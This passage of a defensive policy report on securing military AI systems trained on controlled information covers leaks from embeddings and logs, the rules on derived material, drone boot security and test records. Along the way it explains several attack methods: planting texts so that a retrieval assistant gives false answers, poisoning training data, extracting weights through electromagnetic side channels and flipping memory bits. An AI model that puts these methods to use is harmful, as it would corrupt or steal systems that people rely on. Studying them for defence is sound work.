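| Mistral's mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |

Many of the inexact reconstructions were close in meaning to the originals. The health-related instructions may have been easier to reconstruct because they used repetitive phrases, as repair reports do. But an index often stores whole paragraphs, which are probably harder to reconstruct than a single short sentence. The researchers also did not measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers, and a part number with one wrong digit might be useless to a thief.

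The attack takes little compute. Training both models for OpenAI's embedder took about two and a half days on five graphics processors. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer method, Zero2Text, that needs no training or leaked examples, only the ability to send texts to the victim's embedder. A contractor could make this harder by running a private embedder, though *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites an attack designed for thieves who cannot query the target.

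The thief may not need any of these methods. Many systems store the original text beside each embedding because the assistant has to insert readable passages into its prompts, so anyone who copies such an index also gets the repair reports.

### What prompts, outputs and debugging logs keep

Logs often contain the most readable copies of protected information. To find out why the assistant gave a bad answer, an engineer needs the question, the passages that the software retrieved, the full prompt and the model's output. A debugging log may record all of these, along with the user's name and the time. If the program crashes, an error-reporting tool may copy the input that caused the crash to another company's server. Even if the contractor has protected the repair reports carefully, a log file that nobody thinks of as a document store may contain hundreds of excerpts from them.

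An unprotected storage area belonging to the AI service 302.ai came to light in October 2026. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 AI chat logs with personal information, according to findings by the security news site Cybernews relayed in Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the files also included business documents. Cybernews did not confirm that anyone had accessed the files maliciously, so the incident is evidence of what such a service keeps, not of theft.

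An experiment by HD Moore of Dragos, an industrial security company, provides stronger evidence of theft. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique fake secret such as a password or a cloud access key. The team sent each secret to only one provider and controlled the systems that the secrets appeared to unlock. When someone tried to use a secret, Moore could tell which route had leaked it.

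Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reported breaches at three providers. Moore also found that some services ignored settings meant to stop them from keeping prompts. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* adds that OpenRouter, which passes prompts to many model providers, removed three of those providers. Dragos sells security products and has an interest in alarming results, but an attempt to use a password that appeared in only one prompt is hard to explain unless that prompt leaked. A contractor therefore cannot rely on a "zero retention" setting without checking it.

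A contractor that sends CUI to an outside AI service already has to use a cloud provider that meets the FedRAMP requirement. The more likely failure is that an engineer pastes a failed prompt into an unapproved chatbot to ask what went wrong, without noticing that half of the prompt is a repair report.

### Planted documents in the index

An attacker who can write to the index can also change the assistant's answers without modifying the model. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose a question and a false answer, then added five texts to a database of millions of texts. The system gave the false answer about 90% of the time.

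Each planted text had to rank highly in the search and then lead the model to give the false answer. The attackers could make it rank highly by starting it with the question itself, and they had another language model write the rest as a passage supporting the false answer. A large database gave little protection, because the system retrieved only five passages for each question by default, and five successful plants could leave no room for a true one.

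The attackers had to know the question in advance, and current models may be more sceptical than those of 2024. But mechanics ask predictable questions, such as how much corrosion is acceptable on a certain panel. Someone with access to one mechanic's account could file five false repair reports that overstate the limit, and the assistant might repeat the false limit to every unit.

Planted reports take effect as soon as the software indexes them, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until the engineers retrain the model. Planted reports are also easier to investigate and remove, because they are readable text and an administrator can delete them without retraining. The contractor should therefore record who added each document, have the assistant show its sources, and require review before ordinary users can add reports to the index.

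### What the rules say about derived material

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees the government-wide CUI programme. In Notice 2026-01, dated 30 March, ISOO (2026) prohibits agency staff from entering CUI into AI systems connected to environments that do not meet the standards for protecting it. Because the prohibition refers to any AI system that is "Internet-enabled", a strict reading would also cover cloud systems already authorised for CUI, although ISOO probably meant only systems that do not meet the standards.

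The ISOO notice is mainly about what goes into an AI system. ISOO acknowledges that some systems change their internal parameters in response to new information, but does not say whether the changed parameters become CUI, and does not mention embeddings or logs. The notice's prohibition is directed at agency staff. The CUI regulation (reproduced by CustomsMobile) applies to companies only indirectly, through their agreements with the government.

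The U.S. Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (July 2026) comes closer to answering the question. It states that CUI remains controlled after encryption until someone formally decontrols it, as does "the data (plain or cipher text) representing it". A contractor may not put encrypted CUI on a cloud service that fails the FedRAMP requirement, even if the provider cannot read it.

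One could argue that an embedding "represents" a repair report, as an encrypted file does. The comparison is fairly good for a search index, since an attacker can sometimes recover a report's words from its embedding. It is weaker for a model's weights, because nobody can get all the repair reports back out of the assistant, while anyone with the key can decrypt a whole file exactly. The Pentagon's answers do not mention AI, so contractors can't tell whether officials would accept the comparison in either case.

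The DFARS clause on covered defense information includes data sets and executable software code among its examples of technical information, and a set of weights resembles both. This resemblance supports treating weights as CUI, but they would be CUI only if they also fell within a category that a law, regulation or government-wide policy protects.

Neither ISOO's notices nor the Pentagon's CMMC answers settle whether a model fine-tuned on CUI is CUI. In Notice 2026-07, issued in September, ISOO (2026) requires agencies to give prime contractors specific guidance on identifying CUI in information the contractors develop. Agencies must also have a process for challenging a CUI designation. The drone contractor could therefore ask the Air Force for a written decision on whether the weights, index and logs would be CUI before it builds the assistant.

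### Protecting by default or measuring first

The argument for treating derived items as CUI by default is that releasing one that turns out to reveal CUI cannot be undone. If the contractor publishes the assistant's weights and someone later finds a better extraction method, the contractor cannot recall the copies. Inversion attacks already need less access than they did in 2023. The rule is also easy to follow, since an engineer only has to know that CUI went in. It might cost little at first, because the fine-tuned weights already sit in a training environment that has to meet the CUI requirements.

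Opponents can reply that the rule has no obvious limit. If the damage detector's weights are CUI, then the compressed copy on every drone is too, and perhaps also the detector's answers and a chart of its accuracy, since all of them derive from controlled photographs. Each new item would bring more computers into the assessment, and contractors already complain that excessive marking of ordinary documents has this effect. A rule that protected everything could also make people careless about the few files that contain repair reports.

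One compromise is to protect a derived item until someone has measured how much it reveals. To test the assistant, the engineers could invent 300 part numbers, insert them into copies of repair reports about as often as real ones appear, and keep a matched set out of training. They would then try to extract both sets. If they recovered none of the 300, the true extraction rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence, assuming the invented numbers resemble the real ones. Among 5,000 real part numbers, that could mean up to about 50 leaks. The Air Force would have to decide whether that risk was acceptable.

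The engineers would need to try to extract secrets themselves instead of relying on indirect scores. Noor and colleagues tested whether common measures of memorisation could predict which secrets an attacker would recover. The best measure had an AUC of 0.69, and another had 0.54, barely better than guessing. A direct test covers only the attacks that the engineers try, so they would have to repeat it whenever a much better method appeared, as well as after each retraining.

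| Item | If protected by default | What opponents would object to | What measurement could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage detector's weights | CUI | Every drone and copy of the model would hold CUI | Whether an attacker can rebuild recognisable aircraft photographs |
| Assistant's weights | CUI | Every computer that runs the assistant would hold CUI | Whether it repeats part numbers or passages from reports |
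| Search index | CUI | Even an index without readable text would count | How much text an attacker can rebuild, if the index holds only embeddings |
| Logs | CUI | Error counts and timings would count as well | Very little, because prompts and pictures are readable copies |

Existing rules already cover logs. A repair report remains CUI when the software pastes it into a prompt, and so does an aircraft photograph in a flight log. Recording less is the sensible way to limit the burden. The engineers could keep error counts and timings in one file and send full prompts to a protected store that deletes them after a few weeks.

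The index should also count as CUI. Most indexes contain the text itself, and the measured rates of recovering text from embeddings are too high to treat embeddings stored alone as harmless. It is less certain that the assistant's weights carry CUI, but the results on repeated secrets justify protecting the weights until a test shows that they don't.

The case for protecting the damage detector by default is weaker because rebuilding its training photographs is so unreliable. The Air Force might still want to keep the weights secret because they reveal the detector's blind spots. That reason doesn't depend on CUI in the training data, so it would apply equally to a model trained entirely on public photographs.

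## Whether devices in the field can be kept inside the boundary

The contractor has to put a copy of the damage detector's weights, which reveal its blind spots, on every drone. Guards and administrators control who can touch the computers in a data centre, but a thief who takes a drone from a hangar abroad can open it and study it for months. A drone may also spend days without a network connection, during which the contractor cannot monitor it or send it an urgent fix.

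An official would normally authorise the drone as part of the deployed system, but the Army has made an exception for small drones. The Department of the Army (2026) lets commanders fly drones of up to 55 pounds without an authorisation to operate, as long as the drone and its controllers never connect to the Pentagon's network. The exception does not cover drones that collect intelligence. The Army's chief information officer acknowledged that buying networked drones quickly and in large numbers meant accepting more cybersecurity risk. Under this rule, an Army inspection drone that saved its pictures to a memory card could fly without an official formally accepting its risk.

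### Testing the converted file

Besides compressing the model, the engineers convert it into a program specific to the drone's processor. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) explains that TensorRT, Nvidia's conversion software, times several ways of doing each calculation and keeps the fastest. Two conversions of the same weights can therefore produce different programs, which may round numbers differently.

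Tzoumas (2026), in *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility*, warns that the converted file differs from the one evaluators reviewed, and that a fielded device is hard to reach for another check. Latent AI, which published the paper, sells software for such devices. The warning is plausible, but the size of the difference varies between models, so engineers have to measure it in their own.

The engineers should run the original and converted models on the same photographs and have a mechanic look at every disagreement, because two models with the same overall score can miss different cracks. If each model finds 950 of 1,000 cracks, the converted one could still miss 50 that the original found and find the 50 that the original missed.

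The contractor should also convert the model once, on a drone of the same type as the fleet, then test and sign that exact file. If each drone did its own conversion, the contractor could not sign the results in advance. A single conversion works best when the drones are identical, but the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) encourages commanders to 3D-print parts and buy key components themselves. A file built for one processor generally will not run on a different one, so each type of processor needs its own conversion, test and signature.

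### A protected start-up

Suppose the drone runs on a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer of a kind common in drones and robots. Secure boot checks its software at start-up, beginning with a hardware root of trust, a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite. Before delivery, the contractor permanently burns a fingerprint of its public key into the chip's fuses. When the drone starts, fixed code in the chip uses that key to check the signature on the first piece of start-up software. wolfSSL's *Bare-Metal Secure Boot on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin with wolfBoot* describes how the chain of signed firmware continues from there. If every stage checks the next, up to the operating system and the drone's own program, the drone will not start after a thief installs different software.

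A signature check at start-up may not protect a device if the signed software has a flaw. Kaiser's *Security Advisory* describes one that the security company ONEKEY found in Nvidia's start-up script for the Jetson Xavier, Orin and Thor. Someone holding the device could take full control early in the start-up and obtain the key to the encrypted disk. The signature check did not prevent this because the script was genuine. ONEKEY told Nvidia on 20 May 2026 and published on 3 September, when one software branch still had no fix. *CVE-2026-24154* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records a similar Jetson flaw from March. The contractor should install the fixed versions, lock the start-up menu with a password and burn its own keys into the device instead of relying on the defaults. A drone that is away from the network will stay vulnerable until it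 returns.

Attackers can also break into a device by physically interfering with it. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) defeated all the boot security of an older Nvidia chip, the Tegra X2, by briefly disturbing its power supply. *When Flash Reveals Its Secrets* (2026), a Black Hat conference talk summary, reports that this kind of attack has low success rates and a significant risk of destroying the processor. But an enemy who captures many drones can destroy some and keep trying on the rest. Suppose, as an invented example, that each attempt is four times as likely to destroy the chip as to succeed. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens would break into one drone in five on average. With ten drones, the chance of breaking into at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

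Secure boot blocks unsigned software but keeps no record of what ran. Measured boot adds one. Before each program starts, the chip computes a hash of it (a short code that depends on the whole file) and combines this with the value already in a protected register:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program).

Changing any program, or the order in which the programs run, changes the final value, so the drone can show which software it started with. No later program can erase the record. The record does not cover changes made in memory after start-up, and a genuine program with a flaw still produces the expected value.

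The drone then decrypts the weights, which it stores in encrypted form. The chip releases the key only if the final value matches one that the contractor approved. This stops a thief who removes the storage from reading it on another computer. Each drone needs a different key, because otherwise breaking into one would open the storage of all. NVD's *CVE-2026-24148* (2026) records an insecure default on the Jetson Xavier and Orin that could expose encrypted data on devices sharing a machine identifier.

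Encryption does not protect the weights while the model is running, because the processor needs them in readable form. A drone that can start unattended will also decrypt the weights for anyone who steals it. The Air Force could require a mechanic to insert a separate hardware key before each flight, which would help as long as nobody left the key in the drone.

### Updates and the return to the network

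The drone receives a new model over the network or from a memory card. It checks a signature that covers the converted file, the version number and the type of drone. The check uses the public key already on the drone, so it works without a network. The drone writes the new model beside the old one and switches to it only after it has started correctly. The signature check stops anyone without the signing key from substituting a model, but the drone will accept a model that someone corrupted before the contractor signed it.

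An older model also has a genuine signature, so an attacker could reinstall one with a known weakness. To prevent this, the chip keeps a counter that can only go up, and the drone will not load any model with a version number below it. If a new release is faulty, the contractor has to re-sign the previous model under a higher number to return to it.

The counter does not show whether a newer model exists, so it does not protect the drone if an attacker blocks updates. The contractor could make models expire, but that might ground the drone on a long deployment when the unit needs it most. For inspections, a warning after two weeks and a hard limit after two months would be a reasonable compromise.

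When the drone regains contact, the contractor's server sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the start-up record and the counter, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. If the values match an approved version, the server lets the drone connect to the update service; otherwise, the drone stays isolated until a technician examines it.

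A good report shows what the drone is running now, but not whether someone copied the weights last week or put a false aircraft in front of the camera, so the unit also needs to record who had the drone and when.

### Recovering the weights from a running chip

Attackers can sometimes recover weights without breaking the start-up protection. A processor's electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it handles. An attacker who knows the input can predict the emissions for each possible value of a weight and keep the value whose prediction best fits many measurements.

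Horvath and colleagues recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image-recognition network on a Jetson Nano, and 316 from the first layer on a Jetson Orin Nano. On the older Jetson Nano, they needed ten days to collect the measurements, one or two days to align them, and then about six minutes for each weight. At that rate, one computer would need about 57 years to recover a model with five million weights. The work is easy to split up, so 1,000 computers could do it in about three weeks. The researchers lacked the resources to recover a whole model but thought a state or a well-funded company could.

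The method has since become more efficient. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on an Orin Nano. About 100,000 measurements were typically enough, compared with up to three million in the earlier attack on that computer. They also point out that some developers fine-tune a public model by training only a small set of additional weights. A thief can download the public model and has to recover only the additional weights, so a drone contractor that fine-tuned its model this way would make theft easier.

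In an exploratory experiment, researchers detected emissions from a much larger graphics processor, an RTX 4090, from a metre away and through glass. Recovering a whole model from a signal is far harder than detecting the signal, but keeping people at least a few centimetres away from the chip may not always be enough to protect the model.

Shielding the chip, adding electrical noise or shuffling the order of calculations would make the attack harder, though some of these measures slow the model. Nvidia responded to the 2023 findings by advising users to prevent physical access, which is impossible once the drone is in enemy hands. Limiting use may be more practical. If each insertion of the mechanic's key allowed 5,000 pictures, an attacker who needed 100,000 measurements would have to obtain about 20 authorisations or get past secure boot.

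A thief who only wants an imitation could instead train one on the model's answers to thousands of pictures. The same limit would slow this down.

### Memory errors that ruin a model

Rowhammer attacks read certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. One flipped bit can greatly change a weight stored as a 16-bit floating-point number, because five of its bits hold an exponent. Flipping the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.25 becomes 16,384. A weight stored as an 8-bit integer is less exposed, since a flip changes it by at most half the format's range. But compressed models often keep some values in floating point, as the network on the Orin Nano did.

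University of Toronto researchers used Nvidia workstation cards in three recent experiments. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that the attack worked on such a card. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used it to take control of the card's memory, and *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced enough bit flips to overcome error correction, the defence Nvidia had recommended.

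| Attack | Cards | Error correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | Off | Eight flips found; a single flip cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56–80% |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | Off | Accuracy fell from as high as 80% to zero; attackers could also read model weights and take over the host computer |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Off | About 72,000–377,000 flips per gigabyte |
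| GPUThor | A6000 | On | About one uncorrectable error an hour, each forcing a reset; attackers could still gain full control |

The attacker has to run a program on the victim's graphics card, but needs only an ordinary user account. GPUHammer also required the attacker and victim to share the card's memory. A drone that runs only signed software gives an outsider little opportunity, unless one of its packages is malicious. A shared machine that analyses the drone's pictures, on the ground or in the cloud, is more exposed.

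None of the three teams attacked a Jetson, which uses a different kind of memory. That memory is not immune. GPUHammer cites an earlier attack on it through the graphics processor built into an ARM chip. OSG (2026), a security notice for a research computing network, reports that Nvidia's updated guidance covers its system-on-chip products as well as its graphics cards.

The contractor should keep error correction on and not share the card with other customers. It could also run the model on 20 reference photographs with known answers before each session. A model that had lost most of its accuracy would almost certainly fail this test. Checking a hash of the weights would miss the GPUBreach attack on accuracy, because the researchers altered the code that used the weights, not the weights themselves. The reference photographs would expose the attack if the damage was done before the check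 ran.

### When field data returns to training

Field data already strongly influences military models. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Tzoumas that a vendor's algorithm for Project Maven, an early military AI programme, was of little use until the government trained it on combat drone video. The Department of Defense also expects AI systems to change during operations as their training data is updated.

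An attacker can corrupt this data without editing a drone's stored records. They could paint false corrosion on a panel, or hide real damage under a patch, and let an untampered drone photograph the panel. The drone would sign the picture with a valid signature. A captured drone is worse, because an attacker who controls its software can also make it sign invented pictures.

A memory card from a drone that never connects to a network can still carry poisoned pictures into a training computer. The Department of the Army makes commanders responsible for protecting the data on small drones, but its January rules do not mention retraining. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* reports that Army researchers have asked industry for ways to identify data poisoning and manipulated inputs.

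The contractor can reduce the risk before any picture reaches the training data. Each drone should sign and number its records, so that later edits and gaps become visible. New records should go into a separate holding store that the training software cannot read. If a drone has been missing, engineers should reject everything it recorded after the unit last had reliable custody of it, even if its start-up report looks normal.

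A mechanic who has looked at the aircraft, ideally not the one who made the original correction, should confirm the labels, particularly when a record changes a reported crack to a false alarm. Checking every picture this way would take too long, but engineers could have every correction and a random sample of the rest checked.

They should also limit how many pictures one drone can contribute to each round of training. The limit should be a fixed number rather than a percentage of the dataset, because an attacker may need only a few hundred poisoned pictures however large the dataset is. One per cent of 50,000 pictures would be 500, which may be too many. With a limit of 20 per drone, an attacker who needed 250 poisoned pictures would have to control or deceive 13 drones. Poisoning with 250 examples worked on language models, but the number for a vision model could be different.

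Some bad records will still get through. Engineers should test each retrained model on photographs that did not come from the field and keep a list of the records used for each version. If they later find that a drone was compromised, they will have to return to the last model trained without its pictures and retrain from there, because deleting the pictures will not remove their effect from the weights.

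### Protecting the weights or expecting to lose them

One position is that a fielded model is critical technology and the Pentagon should make it very hard to extract. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), a directive last amended in 2020, calls for cost-effective, risk-based protection, with anti-tamper measures "when warranted". These measures are meant to "prevent or delay" exploitation of critical program information in both exported systems and those the US military uses.

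The Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015) defines CPI as elements of a US capability that contribute to a technical advantage and would undermine US military preeminence if compromised. Software algorithms on a device can qualify, so a model could too. The necessary protection depends on how likely an enemy is to obtain the device and how much time and money the United States would need to regain its advantage.

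A model that recognises enemy vehicles through camouflage might well meet this definition, because an enemy with its weights could test new camouflage against it in private. The inspection drone's model probably does not qualify, because it started from a public model and spots corrosion. An unusually revealing record of one aircraft's weaknesses might change that.

*Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, from the Pentagon's acquisition university (DAU), says the programme manager and a more senior acquisition official must both approve the identification. According to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), the Pentagon moved milestone and classification authority for nearly all its unmanned systems to a single new office in June. That office could apply the test more consistently, but it also has to get drones to units quickly.

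The other position is that the enemy will capture drones, so the military should make them cheap to lose. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Secretary Hegseth wanted every Army squad to have small, "expendable" drones by October 2026, and that the Army was looking for models under $2,000. *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (U.S. Army) describes the larger plan. If protective hardware cost $200 per drone, a hypothetical figure, it would add 10% to the price of a $2,000 drone and $60 million to the cost of 300,000, enough to buy 30,000 more drones without it.

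This is a good argument against putting expensive hardware in every airframe, but it applies less well to the model. All the drones may run the same weights, so an enemy who extracts them from one drone learns the blind spots of the whole fleet. To limit the damage from losing a model, the contractor would have to train it for one narrow task, keep secrets out of its training data and replace it often. The drone should also hold no password or key that works anywhere else.

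Both positions support replacing models frequently, because even delaying a thief can be useful. If extraction takes three weeks and the contractor issues a new model every month, the thief has the current weights for only about nine days. The benefit is smaller if the new model has the same weaknesses as the old one, which is likely when engineers retrain it on mostly the same photographs.

For the inspection drone, secure boot, encrypted weights and separate keys are worth having because the Jetson already supports them and they cost little per drone. Heavy shielding probably isn't worth having. The contractor should spend more on protecting the signing key and checking returned data, since a failure in either could affect every drone. A target-recognition model would justify stronger anti-tamper measures, or keeping the model off expendable drones.

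A drone can stay inside the security boundary as long as the unit has custody of it and it reports an approved state. If it goes missing, the contractor should revoke its keys, assume the enemy has its model weights, and treat anything it later sends as coming from outside the boundary.

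## What records can prove about design, training and testing

A fielded drone can report which file it is running, but nobody can tell from the file how the contractor made it or which tests it passed, so someone has to record this during development and testing.

Suppose a researcher announces a backdoor in a popular public vision model. An Air Force officer in charge of 400 inspection drones has to find out whether the drones' model came from the public one. If it did, the officer will also want to know what else went into it, who has changed it since the download, and which tests the exact version in the field has passed. A contractor with good records could answer in an hour, but one without them would have to rely on the memories of its engineers, some of whom may have left.

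An AI bill of materials is meant to record these answers in a form that software can search. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the packages in a program, to models, datasets and hardware.

### The Bynum amendment

In June 2026 Representative Bynum of Oregon submitted an amendment to the 2027 defence bill that would require contractors to provide such a list. The Pentagon would have to change the DFARS so that it could not sign, renew or extend a contract for goods or services that "utilize artificial intelligence" until the contractor had submitted an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials" to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

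The software section is the longest. For every model, whether downloaded, fine-tuned or trained from scratch, the contractor would give the name, version, supplier, origin, lineage, licence and an "integrity reference", presumably a hash. The contractor would also list the software packages and their dependencies, and describe the system's accounts and permissions, its safety filters, its accuracy, and who changed each component, when and why.

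The contractor would record each dataset's supplier, creator, country of origin, sensitivity and processing history in the data section. This section also covers data that a model retrieves while running, so it would include the search index used by the mechanics' maintenance assistant. The hardware section covers processors, storage, network paths and cloud accounts.

The drone contractor has not yet fine-tuned a model when it bids, so the list it submits before the award could describe only the base model and a plan. After the award, it would have to be able to deliver an updated list within 48 hours of a request. If the Pentagon made no request, the contractor could replace the model several times without sending a new list. The scope is also very wide, since a catering company that schedules its staff with AI arguably provides a service that uses AI.

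Whether Congress adopted the amendment is unconfirmed. Submitting an amendment to the House Rules Committee does not put it in the bill. Under a structured rule, members can offer only the amendments that the committee lists in its report (Congressional Research Service, *Offering an Amendment on the House Floor Under a Structured Rule*). LegiList (2026) records that the House rejected the first such rule for the defence bill by 198 votes to 224 on 30 June. The House passed the bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the two chambers on 8 December.

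The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on a test and evaluation repository with regional test hubs and on a pilot of automated tools for securing AI systems' data. Neither heading mentions a bill of materials, but this proves little because Bynum intended the bill-of-materials amendment for Title XV, a different part of the bill. Contractors should treat the amendment as a proposal unless they find it in the enacted law.

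### Official guidance and file formats

In May, seven national agencies and the European Commission published guidance on SBOMs for AI that covers much of the same information (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). It groups the information into seven clusters: the record itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security, and performance indicators. The guidance is voluntary. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI says it expects the guidance to change as AI develops.

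The G7 agencies ask for a hash of each model and dataset, and for each model's lineage, including any earlier model that the developer fine-tuned or distilled to make it. The hash and lineage matter most to the officer with 400 drones, because they connect a file on a drone to a named public model.

In July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies updated the requirements for ordinary software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) also applies to AI software, but adds no fields for it and refers readers to the G7 guidance. It lets the writer of an SBOM leave out files that are not code. A contractor could reasonably read that as permission to omit the weights, so an ordinary SBOM for the drone might list every image-processing package but not the model.

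| What the customer asks | Bynum amendment | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is in this model? | Lineage, training data, packages | Lineage, training data, packages | Packages; weights optional |
| Who changed it? | A log of who, when and why | Producers, version and date | Producer and version |
| Which tests did this version pass? | Accuracy and similar figures | Security measures and figures such as uptime | No field |
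| Does a new flaw affect it? | Updated list within 48 hours of a request | Links to vulnerability databases | Standard identifiers and a new list for each version |

Bynum covers testing in the least detail, asking for accuracy figures but not explicitly requiring the contractor to link each figure to a particular file or identify the data used to measure it. A contractor could therefore meet the requirement with a score from a version it has since replaced.

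A bill of materials also needs a file format that other organisations' software can read. Bynum requires a machine-readable list but does not choose a format. CISA names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two in wide use and advises buyers to accept any widely used format that works with others. Both can describe AI. SPDX 3.0 added separate profiles for AI models and datasets, and CycloneDX has a component type for machine learning models. *Minimum Elements*, a draft mapping posted on GitHub, records datasets as components of type "data" and puts the training method in an attached model card, a short description of the model. Many of these fields are optional, so a contractor can leave them empty and still produce a valid file. The contract therefore has to name the fields the customer wants.

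### What Instruction 8430.01 covers

Instruction 8430.01 already binds the Pentagon's own organisations, unlike the amendment and the G7 guidance. An earlier draft appears to have gone further. code.mil's *Play*, a Pentagon guide to working with AI agents, describes a draft numbered 8430.AA that introduced an "AI Bill of Materials". The final version's paragraph on AI transparency drops that name and calls for a record "analogous to the SBOM".

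The Department of War limits this record to the models, versions and significant datasets that a team uses "to generate or test software". That includes coding assistants and models that write test cases but, read narrowly, excludes the drone's own vision model. The paragraph's heading, "AI in Software Development", supports the narrow reading, although its stated purpose of tracing "AI-driven components" supports a broader one.

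All software that runs on the department's networks and systems must have machine-readable evidence of its components, build process and security. An SBOM must include third-party packages and everything they depend on. The department also wants provenance, defined as a verifiable history of the software's origin and build process. A model's weights could fall under these rules if officials treat them as software, but the rules describe building a program and don't specifically address training data.

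Officials use this evidence in the authorisation process, including the Assess Only route used for models. When a Pentagon software platform supplies it in the standard form, other authorising officials are supposed to accept it instead of repeating the assessment. A contractor working on such a platform could therefore save time on its second sale, a better incentive than most compliance rules offer.

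The instruction exempts software developed with research and prototyping money until it moves into acquisition or operational use. Many military AI projects begin with such funding. If the drone started as a prototype, the contractor might have had no duty to keep records while its engineers chose the base model and labelled the first photographs. By the time the duty began, some of that history could be impossible to reconstruct.

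### A sample record for the inspection drone

The five entries in the record below are invented. Each has an identifier and lists its parent, which is the item it came from or applies to. The digest is a hash of the file, shortened here to four characters.

| Identifier | Item | Parent | Digest | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-01 | Base vision model, release 2.1 | Unknown | 7c1e | Downloaded 3 March from the developer's own page; training data unknown |
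| D-01 | 50,000 photographs of damaged aircraft | Air Force archive | a94b | CUI; names of the labelling firm and the mechanics who checked its work |
| R-01 | Training run and the weights it produced | M-01 and D-01 | 2f60 | Date, engineer, settings, training code and package list |
| C-01 | Compressed copy for the drone's processor | R-01 | e518 | Conversion software and its version |
| T-01 | Test report | C-01 | 90d3 | Test plan dated 2 April; 1,000 cracks on aircraft absent from D-01; 940 found |

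When the researcher announces the backdoor, the officer searches for M-01 and follows the links down to R-01 and C-01. The officer then compares C-01's digest with that of the model file on each drone. A match means that the drone runs a descendant of the suspect model, but the engineers would have to test whether the backdoor survived fine-tuning and compression. The links upwards from C-01 show what went into it and which engineer ran the training.

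The test report's parent is C-01, the compressed file, so anyone can check that the tested file and the fielded file have the same digest. If the engineers had tested before compressing, the parent would be R-01, and the report would apply to weights that were never fielded.

The same links help after a poisoning attack. If the unit learns in August that someone tampered with one drone's pictures in May, the contractor can search for every training run that used them. This works only if the record treats each batch of field pictures as a separate dataset. If engineers kept adding pictures to a single entry called "field data", the record would connect the bad pictures to every model trained since the spring.

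### Making a test result count

T-01 is useful only if the test was fair. The engineers should write the test plan before they see any results. The plan should state which photographs they will use, the confidence level at which the model reports a crack, what counts as finding one, and the pass mark. They should give the Air Force a dated copy, so that nobody can lower the pass mark later.

Without a fixed plan, a contractor can pass by trying repeatedly. Suppose a model that is not good enough still has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the engineers test 20 such models and report only the best score, the chance that at least one passes is

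1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%,

assuming that the results are independent. The contractor should therefore record every attempt, including the failures.

The test photographs must also stay out of training. A drone may photograph the same panel several times in a few seconds, so if the engineers divide the photographs at random, nearly identical pictures will end up in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by memorising them. Suppose it finds 85% of the cracks on aircraft that were not in its training data, but all of the cracks in memorised pictures. If 30% of the test cracks come from memorised pictures, its score will be 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 85%, or 89.5%. It would pass a test with a pass mark of 88%, which it would fail if all the test photographs showed new aircraft.

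Dividing the data by aircraft avoids this, since every picture of one aircraft goes to the same side. Comparing digests would catch only exact copies, because cropping a picture changes its digest. The engineers therefore also need software that looks for similar images. They should not test on photographs that have ever been public, since the base model's developer may have trained on them.

A good test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. Each time the engineers adjust the model in response to their score, they fit it a little more closely to those particular photographs. The Air Force could keep a set of photographs secret from the contractor, run the test itself and return only the score. It would have to pay mechanics to inspect the aircraft and establish the right answers, but the contractor would find it much harder to tune the model to the test.

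The report should give counts as well as percentages. A model that finds 47 of 50 cracks and one that finds 940 of 1,000 both score 94%, but the margin of error at 95% confidence is about seven percentage points for the first and 1.5 for the second. The engineers should also report false alarms, because a model that marks every panel as cracked will find every crack.

The contractor has to decide which changes call for a new test. Any change to the weights requires one, including retraining, compression and conversion for another processor. Other changes can alter the model's answers without changing the weights' digest, such as a new version of the package that resizes images or a different confidence threshold. The test report should therefore identify the surrounding software and settings too.

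Repeating the whole test after each minor software update would be slow, so engineers can instead run the unchanged weights on a fixed set of photographs before and after the update. If every answer is the same, the old test result probably still holds. If any answer differs, they repeat the full test. The set should include photographs of faint cracks, because the answers for these are most likely to change.

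### American and British test requirements

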